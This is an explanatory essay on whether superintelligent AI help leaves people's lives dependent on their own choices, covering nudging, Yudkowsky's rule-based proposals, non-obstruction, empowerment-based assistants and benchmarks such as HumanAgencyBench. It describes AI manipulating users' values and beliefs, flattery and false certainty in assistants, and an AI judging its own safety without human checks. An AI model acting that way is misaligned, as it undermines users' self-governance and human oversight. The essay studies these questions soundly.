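Suppose an AI decided two years ago that a man should become a joiner. It showed him many films about workshops and hid other careers from him until he wanted to be a joiner. It then asks him what he would like to do, and he says joinery. His career now depends entirely on his answer, because the AI will enrol him on whatever course he names.

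His choice of joinery did not depend on the values he had two years earlier. If he had wanted to be a nurse back then, the AI would have worked on him for longer and he would still have said joinery. The AI again guaranteed the outcome, this time by changing what he wanted. Requiring the outcome to depend on his earlier values would not be enough to make him autonomous. An AI could find out what each person values and train them to want the opposite. The results would then depend perfectly on people's earlier values, but none of these people would be governing themselves.

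These people lack authenticity because manipulation has produced their values. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, reports a test by the philosopher John Christman, on which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Establishing whether an AI has manipulated its users therefore requires asking whether they endorse their decisions on reflection, as well as observing what they do.

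A superintelligence that could shape a man's taste in careers could probably also shape how he reflected on it. Buijsman and colleagues propose a basic condition on the history of his values, which is that he must be able to become aware that they have shifted. Otherwise he cannot judge whether the shift fits the kind of person he is. They admit that philosophers disagree about what makes such shifts authentic. Parents and friends also shape people in ways that nobody notices, so the condition may rule out too much. But the man does face the problem it is meant to address, because he cannot object to an influence he does not know about.

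This can already happen on a small scale. Buijsman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others, in which participants wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a biased AI. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to reflect the AI's bias. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when they already agreed with it, and only 30% when they disagreed.

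### The Culture, where superintelligences do the important work

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels whose members seem to have excellent options. They live for about four hundred years in perfect health and have no use for money. Superintelligences called Minds run their ships and cities, and anyone who wants something can ask a Mind how to get it. A citizen's home, friends and pastimes depend on her choices.

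Yudkowsky complains that these choices matter too little. The Culture's games are extremely complicated but have no lasting consequences for the players' lives. Its people want to feel useful, so the Culture does good works in less advanced civilizations, though the Minds could do that work better and faster. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in the first Narnia film, who musters the army and defeats the witch while the four children, the supposed heroes, are "just along for the ride".

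Much of this is a loss of importance rather than autonomy. Friendships and love affairs have long and pervasive consequences, so a Culture citizen does quite well by Raz's standard. Yudkowsky objects to having greater minds on the same playing field as humans, where they take over the role of main character. He does not object to their mere existence, because he thinks the universe already contains vast numbers of them. Most people have never been main characters in Yudkowsky's sense, yet many have governed their own lives.

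But Yudkowsky also addresses self-government in the essay when he asks whether people should grow more intelligent at a pace that suits them and then decide what sort of galaxy to create, or whether a superintelligence should decide for them. If the Minds decide, people may control their private lives but not their society. A commenter on the essay replies that humans need something like the Minds because people seeking glory through war have destroyed so many earlier cultures. That might be a good reason to give up collective power, but it does not show that the Culture's people still have it.

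### Nudges, and what explains a choice

Someone can have authentic values, good options and a result that depends on him, and still lack full autonomy. Enoch uses nudging to explain how. A nudge influences a choice by arranging its circumstances, without coercing anyone or removing an option. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. In Enoch's example, a cafeteria owner nudges a customer who keeps kosher by placing the bacon low, but whether the customer eats it still depends on him.

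Enoch compares the customer with an archer. A skilled archer may shoot well and still hit the bullseye by a fluke, but the full achievement is to hit it *because* of her skill. Some philosophers think of knowledge in the same way, as a belief that is true because the person reasoned well. Enoch argues that full autonomy likewise requires a choice to fit someone's commitments because the choice was their own. One can test this by asking why the customer did not take the bacon. Without the nudge, it would be enough to answer that the choice was his and he keeps kosher, but with the nudge, a good answer also has to mention where the owner put the bacon.

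The effect can be a matter of degree. Suppose he resists the bacon on 60% of days when it is at eye level and on 90% when it is lower, and that lowering it never makes him give in on a day when he would otherwise have resisted. Then, on 30 of every 90 days when he resists with the nudge, he does so only because the owner put the bacon lower.

This case is the reverse of Frankfurt's, where Jones had no alternative, yet his own reasons fully explain what he did. The customer could easily do otherwise, but the owner's plan is part of the explanation for what the customer does. If Frankfurt and Enoch are both right, the autonomy of a single decision depends largely on what actually explains it, and dependence on one's own choices is only a rough guide to autonomy.

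An AI that could forecast people's choices would make nudging difficult to avoid. Enoch accepts that no position for the bacon is neutral, and that even an owner who thinks only about profit will influence what people eat. But such an owner does not know what each customer will choose. An AI might know what a customer would choose under every possible arrangement, so in picking an arrangement it would in effect pick his lunch. The customer could improve matters by asking for the bacon to go on the bottom shelf. His own decision would then explain the arrangement, just as the dieter's request explains why his son took the dessert.

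### What autonomy requires besides dependence

Autonomy also requires competence. A toddler who can reach a cooker's controls may determine whether the house burns down, but she is not governing her life. Buijsman and colleagues add that competent people need to know when to doubt their tools. Someone can see that a shovel is damaged, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan. AI systems often lack such warning signs. A doctor who cannot tell which of an AI's recommendations are unreliable cannot tell when following them serves her own aims, even though she makes the final decision.

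The table lists what each person lacks. Prunkl would place most of these under authenticity or under agency, her term for being able to act on one's values with meaningful options.

| Case | Does the result depend on the person's decision? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The woman who leaves her job while an AI stands by | No | The final say |
| The dieter who asked his son for help | Not at dinner | Nothing, unless he has good reason to change his mind |
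| The toddler at the cooker | Yes | Competence |
| The woman with the cups | Yes | Understanding |
| The man whose tastes the AI shaped | Yes | Authenticity |
| The man in the pit | Yes | Choices of any weight |
| The hounded woman | Yes | Choices about anything except survival |
| The nudged customer | Yes | A choice that his own will fully explains |

### What is known about present assistants

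Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, studied some of these conditions in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions do not fit her values. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

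Another Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Since a person's values are seldom clear from a conversation, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as when a user asks an AI to decide whether her partner is a bad person.

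Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day out of a hundred million. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written, then regretted it with comments such as "it wasn't me". Those messages were sent only because the users chose to send them, so these are real examples of dependence without authenticity. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something may never tell the AI.

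In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that users rated those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an assistant respects autonomy.

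Buijsman and colleagues also cite some evidence about competence, from a 2024 study in which AI prompts helped students review each other's work. When the researchers took the prompts away, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. The study did not follow them for long, so it shows dependence on the tool more clearly than a lasting loss of skill.

None of this measures how far results depend on users' choices. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, someone who sees her situation clearly and acts on her values is empowered even if she doesn't get the outcome she wants. They do not count losing the ability to navigate by the stars as disempowering once one has GPS. If the mother told her son everything about her plan for the bridge, he could fully meet their definition even though the result was still guaranteed.

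The figures are also a weak basis for predicting the effects of superintelligent help. The assistants in the study often did harm by flattering people or claiming certainty about things they could not know, and a superintelligence might do less of both. It might also leave fewer signs for researchers to find. For example, a man whose AI wrote perfect love letters would have little reason to regret sending them, even though the words were not his.

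### Component or evidence?

Dependence cannot be the definition of autonomy, because the man in the pit has it and is not autonomous. Nor can every autonomous decision require dependence at the time of acting, because people would then lose autonomy whenever they carried out a plan to bind themselves. Dependence might still be one component of an autonomous life, or only evidence of something else that matters.

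One view holds that dependence on a person's will is only evidence of autonomy. When a result would change with her will, her will usually explains the result, and this explanation is what matters. Frankfurt's intervener and Enoch's nudge are unusual cases in which dependence is a misleading guide. A superintelligent helper could make such cases common, and dependence would then be less useful as evidence just when people most wanted to rely on it.

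The rusted door can test this view because it removes dependence without giving anyone power over the man. His loss was slight because it lasted only one evening. But suppose a woman would, by some natural accident, have ended up with the same career, husband and home whatever she had decided. She chose them for her own reasons and never found out. Someone who thinks she lost nothing should treat dependence as evidence. Raz would have grounds to disagree, since he thinks an autonomous life is marked partly by what it might have been, and her life could not have been different in these ways. Prunkl's requirement of meaningful options also seems to count against the claim that she lost nothing, because options that all lead to the same outcome are not very meaningful.

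Dependence on one's own choices is therefore more plausibly one component of an autonomous life. Some important matters have to depend on a person's choices, but many particular decisions don't. If an AI guarantees that a woman's bills are paid and that she is insured, but leaves her work and friendships to her, she can still govern her life. She loses most of that control if the AI settles her work and friendships and lets her decide which bill to pay first.

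## How an AI could help and still leave results to people

An AI that pays a woman's bills but leaves her friendships to her secures only some of the results in her life. There are several ways to make such a division. Suppose the man on the joinery course finishes it and opens a workshop. An AI could give him £20,000 a year whatever he does, help only when he asks, or step in only to prevent disasters such as his death or the loss of his home. Or it could improve the rules everybody lives by, for instance by running a court that settles any unpaid bill within a week.

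| Form of help | What the AI does if the workshop is failing | What still depends on him |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grant | Pays the same £20,000 | Whether the workshop survives, and all he earns on top of the grant |
| Help on request | Nothing, unless he asks | Whether he gets help, and with what |
| Floor | Nothing, until he is about to lose his home | Everything above the floor |
| Better rules | Nothing | Everything his work can affect under those rules |

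The grant works like the flat-gift AI. If the AI announces one sum in advance and pays it to everyone, the grant is easy to check. But it doesn't help someone whose problem is a bad knee that no surgeon can repair.

An AI that helps only on request can deal with any problem a person is able to describe. The person still makes the choice, but he may do little of the work, because he could save his workshop by saying "save the workshop". He also can't ask about problems he doesn't know he has, such as rotten roof timbers, so the AI needs some policy on when to volunteer a warning.

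### Rules that make no exceptions

Yudkowsky favours better rules. In *Free to Optimize* he reaches this view through *stare decisis*, the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions. He had thought it a foolish reverence for the past, since engineers don't treat their predecessors' designs as binding. The usual justification is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can predict what courts will do. On this view, the law gives people a predictable setting in which they can improve their own lives, and a judge does not have to produce the best result in every case.

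A reader of the essay adds that judges have a reason to look for good rules, instead of favouring the more sympathetic party, when they know their decisions will bind later courts. If a good woman drives carelessly into a loathsome man who was driving carefully, she has to pay. An AI that weighed everyone's character might let her off, but then nobody could tell in advance who would pay for an accident.

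Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should give people a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use, without intervening in individual cases. He compares such rules to gravity. People know that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so instead of praying for it to ignore their airplane, they learn how it works and build accordingly. If something like a god were listening, they would pray to it. Similarly, a joiner would have reason to plead with an AI that sometimes mended a weak joint, but if he had a glue that always held under known conditions, he would have reason to learn about glue. Yudkowsky offers the idea as a minimum standard that any alternative should match.

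Yudkowsky had described a similar future in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), where the superintelligence sets up the better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. But he thought the AI should work out what humanity would agree on after reflection, rather than have programmers build in this future or their own ideals, including his individualism. The economist Robin Hanson replied that a preference for such a procedure is still somebody's preference, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it. That defends the programmers' motives well, but it doesn't answer the objection that people who preferred the old rules would have lost them without a say, however little the AI interfered afterwards.

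The rules also have to be understandable. Yudkowsky rates modern law very poorly because no one person can know all the regulations. He suggests a constitutional rule that one human should be able to read the whole law in a month, sleeping eight hours a night. Readers of *Free to Optimize* showed how hard this would be. One proposed a tax code of about a page that listed the tax brackets and main deductions. Another wanted each higher rate to apply only to the additional income, because otherwise earning one more dollar could cost $2,000. A third expected any tax system worth living under to need far more than several dozen pages, since somebody has to define income and decide how to treat companies.

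It might also be impossible to keep improved rules simple. Enforcing a rule such as "nobody starves" requires something that can recognise people and food, whereas gravity acts on mass. A reader worried that people would in effect live under an alien mind, and suggested that the system might be better if it resembled a person, because people are good at predicting people. Yudkowsky replied that judges' reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but people can predict it because they think in a similar way. They could not predict a mind much smarter than their own this way.

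### An AI that foresees what its rules will do

Another reader asked whether the AI would still determine everything unless the world were so simple that people could outdo it. A superintelligence might compare a million sets of rules, choose one because it foresees that this man will become a contented joiner under it, and never have to interfere again. But he would be in the same position as the woman whose AI gave her a million dollars because it wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750. If he had been inclined towards nursing, the AI would have foreseen that and chosen rules under which he became a joiner anyway.

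This effect depends on whether the rules would have been different if he had been different, and foresight alone does not produce it. If an AI chose the rules because they work well for people in general, his life would still depend on him even if the AI knew his whole life in advance, because he would have faced the same rules whatever he was like.

Short rules that apply to everyone also limit how much an AI could choose in this way. Suppose the rules consist of 100 yes-or-no settings, which gives 2<sup>100</sup> possible sets, and that each person's career comes out like a coin toss under each set. The AI could probably find a set that produced the careers it wanted for about 100 people, but not for many more, because each extra person halves the number of sets that work. The other eight billion people's careers would be out of its control. A rule with an adjustable number gives the AI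 more room, since each decimal digit is worth about three yes-or-no settings. Yudkowsky wanted the rules to be simple so that people could use them, and that simplicity would also protect individuals from an AI that used the rules to plan their lives.

It would protect whole populations less well. People's careers depend on shared conditions, so an AI that wanted most people to become farmers could probably manage it with one rule about land. It may help if, as the readers also suggest, the AI considers the many ways people might live and not only the way it expects them to. It could then prefer rules under which someone inclined to joinery, someone inclined to nursing and someone idle would end up with suitably different lives. Outsiders would find it hard to verify that the AI had chosen the rules for this reason, but it would be some evidence if the AI were willing to keep them when they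 led to results it disliked.

### The cost of not stepping in

If an AI could catch a child falling from a window but refused because exceptions to the usual effects of gravity make the world less predictable, she would die to preserve a predictability she could never benefit from. Wanting outcomes to depend on people's own choices doesn't support the refusal, because if she died, she could make no more choices that affect outcomes.

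But rescue can be a general rule rather than an exception. If the AI catches everyone who falls, people can rely on being caught as they rely on gravity, and nobody has to plead for help. Yudkowsky's proposal is therefore compatible with a floor of this kind. Some climbers would stop using ropes. Others might want the danger, and the AI could let adults decline rescue in advance, much as patients can refuse future treatment while they are still conscious.

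It is harder to say what the AI should do when failure would not kill anyone. In the invented bakery figures, a guarantee keeps every bakery open, while a trust fund and a forecasting tool save 80 out of 100 bakeries whose owners work hard. Leaving the result to the owners therefore means that 20 hard-working people lose their bakeries, and some of them would have preferred the guarantee. The AI could ask each owner beforehand. A woman who mainly wants her street to have fresh bread might take the guarantee, and one who wants to find out whether she can run a business might refuse it. But a person's own preference should not be enough when failure would harm others. A surgeon may want to find out whether he can operate unaided, but his patient has more at stake than he does.

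A floor also misses slow decline. A man might drink a little more and see his friends a little less each year for decades without coming close to losing his home. An AI that waited for a disaster would never step in, so an AI should at least offer help without waiting for one.

### Non-obstruction

Researchers have tried to state the aim precisely enough for a machine to follow. In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a condition he called non-obstruction. It starts with a set *S* of goals that a person might have. For each goal *P*, let *V<sub>P</sub>* be how well the person would do by that goal if they pursued it with the abilities they actually have. An AI is non-obstructive if turning it on leaves them no worse off for any of these goals:

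*V<sub>P</sub>*(AI on) ≥ *V<sub>P</sub>*(AI off), for every *P* in *S*

Turner illustrates this with a small game in which a person can leave an AI off and choose between donuts and dogs, or turn it on and let it choose, in which case it always chooses pancakes. This suits someone who likes pancakes best, but it obstructs anyone who prefers dogs. Once the AI is on, the result no longer depends on what the person wants. An AI that hands over a large sum of money and shuts itself off would usually leave the result up to the person, because money is useful for many goals, including opposite ones.

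Turner meant the condition as a way to understand why people want AIs they can correct, not as a method for building one, and he supported it with thought experiments. One weakness is that the condition compares an AI's effects with what would happen if the AI were left off. If a different, hostile AI would otherwise have destroyed everyone next year, an AI that destroyed everyone then would count as obstructing nobody.

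A critic pointed out another weakness, that the condition forbids good trade-offs. Suppose a person does not yet know which of two goals is really theirs, and their present plan serves one fully and the other at 40%. An AI that knew of a plan serving the first at 99% and the second far better could not mention it if doing so would lower the first even slightly. In discussion, Turner suggested allowing a small margin, so that the AI might have to preserve only 98% of what the person could have achieved. This solves the problem when the loss is small.

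A more serious problem for dependence is that the top-up AI can pass the non-obstruction test. Suppose the goals in *S* all have the form "have at least this much money". Without the AI, the woman can reach any target up to $999,750. With it, she can reach any target up to $1,000,000, so it obstructs none of them, although her work no longer affects her total. The AI fails only if *S* also includes goals such as ending the year poor or having her income reflect her effort, so non-obstruction protects dependence only when someone has thought to include such goals.

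### Assistants that widen a person's options

Another approach trains an assistant to raise a person's empowerment, which measures in bits how much their actions can affect what happens later, without having to guess what the person wants. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added this aim to an assistant's ordinary training reward. Because empowerment is slow to compute, they used a substitute based on how much the states that follow vary across the person's possible actions. The method did better than assistants that guess a person's goal in cases where the goal was ambiguous or missing from the list of candidates. They also ran a study in which people steered a simulated spacecraft with the assistant's help.

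*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the approach practical in more complex settings by training a neural network to estimate how strongly the person's actions influence later states. The resulting assistant outperformed earlier methods on artificial tests and also worked in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together. With either method, an assistant can still score well by giving someone control over things they don't care about, a problem Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrated with useless switches.

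Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant learns from existing text to write code that is easy to predict and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer. In a separate test with simulated programmers, it raised their success rate on hard problems by an average of 192%, to nearly three times the rate with a conventionally trained assistant.

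This is a sensible design for present assistants, which have trouble predicting many human decisions. It would work much less well for a superintelligence. If an AI could predict every line, it would write the whole program without stopping for the person to decide anything. A predictable decision can also still matter to the person making it. Anyone who knew the joiner could have guessed which course he would choose, but he might still have wanted to choose it himself.

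Helping one person can also harm another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested assistants in simulated grid worlds with more than one human. An assistant that maximised its own user's empowerment could greatly reduce a bystander's influence and rewards. For instance, it would be rewarded for clearing a corridor for its user even if it pushed the boxes into another person's doorway. Training the assistant to raise everyone's empowerment together reduced the harm but also lowered its user's rewards.

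Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective with this problem in mind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The objective starts from a measure of how likely each person would be to attain each of many possible goals, allowing for people's limited rationality and for social norms. It combines these chances across people and over time, giving extra weight to people with little power and to avoiding risk. The AI maximises the total only "softly", so it favours better actions without always taking the one with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in a range of simplified situations, and conclude cautiously that this might be safer than maximising people's utility directly. Somebody still has to make the political decisions of which goals to list and how much one person's power may fall so that another's can rise.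 An error in the AI's model of the world would also affect everyone at once.

### Doing what people intend, until they have fewer choices

Most work on AI safety aims at systems that do what people intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this is not enough to protect human agency, even if the AI is honest, understands people's values perfectly and seeks no power for itself. They reason that biology and society already shape what people intend, and a superintelligent adviser would shape it too. People could still feel in control while their power over the world shrank.

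A simulation supports the argument. An artificial person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The actions' values drift at random. An AI works out which action is currently best and raises its value by 1/200 as much as the random fluctuations. By the end of 10,000 steps, the person almost always chooses the same action. The person also collects far more reward than without the AI, so someone counting only rewards would see nothing wrong. The result is similar when the AI works only from what it knows of the person's original values.

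Such a weak push can matter because it always goes in the same direction. Random steps of size 1 partly cancel, so 10,000 of them typically move a value by about 100, while 10,000 pushes of 1/200 in one direction move it by 50. But the effect is built into the simulation, because the AI changes the value of whatever it recommends. The simulation also doesn't show that the person is worse off. Someone who tries four hobbies and settles on one has narrowed their choices without losing their autonomy.

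The proposed remedy is to give the AI a separate measure of a person's agency, based on the goals they could still pursue, and to penalise any action that removes some of those goals. A penalty high enough to rule out all such losses would go too far, because nearly every serious commitment closes off alternatives. A woman who marries one man can't also marry another, and an AI that helped her with the wedding should not count this as damage.

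A reader of the post replied that people want to have several good options and to choose between them by their own reasoning, so an AI that really learned human values would learn this too. Agency would then be part of the general problem of teaching an AI what people value. The post's author answered that agency needs priority and probably has to stay outside the ordinary weighing of goals, because human values are flexible and biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shrink. The simulation can't be used to settle this disagreement, because the person's values, which its AI knows, are only about the four actions and don't include a wish to keep all four available.

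The paper also concludes that AIs, rather than people, will have to judge whether an AI is safe for human agency, because people could not detect the harm. This may be true of harm that comes through slow changes in what people want. But people would then have to give up much of their control in order to protect it, and Pettit's worry about unchecked power applies strongly to an AI that is the only judge of its own effects. The later conference version, *Position* (2024), is more careful. It drops the claim that the loss of agency is guaranteed and says that preserving people's long-term agency "may be a more robust standard" than intent alone.

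### How present assistants respond

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how far AI assistants support their users' agency, which they define as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through action. They chose six kinds of response that they think support agency and had an AI model write 500 test messages for each. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the answers of 25 assistants by deducting points for listed faults.

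| Response tested | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even when it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Declining to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
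| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser, for example | 33.0% |

No company's models did well at everything. Anthropic's had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation (25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's). xAI's were the best at correcting misinformation (50.6%) but the worst at leaving important decisions to the user (17.8%). Most assistants hesitated over such decisions and then recommended something anyway.

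Newer models were not reliably better. Four of the most recent scored between 62.2% and 81.4% for asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored under 10%. But Anthropic's Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24% for maintaining social boundaries, down from 89% to 94% for its Claude 3.5 models. The companies have released many models since, so these figures are better evidence that such habits can change quickly than of how current assistants behave.

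The scoring is fairly consistent but open to dispute. In a check with 468 people, o3 agreed with the average human score more closely than individual people agreed with one another (0.583 versus 0.320, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The test messages are all in English, and each gets a single reply, whereas an assistant may influence a user mostly over months of conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

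The test on important decisions shows why that warning is justified. In its messages, the user explains why they want the assistant to decide for them, for instance because they are under stress, and the assistant scores well by declining. This makes sense if the assistant's judgement is poor, as the researchers assume of present models. But a person can autonomously hand over a decision, as the joiner did with his medical appointments. An assistant far wiser than its users would score perfectly on this test if it always refused such requests, even though it would be ignoring their decision to delegate.
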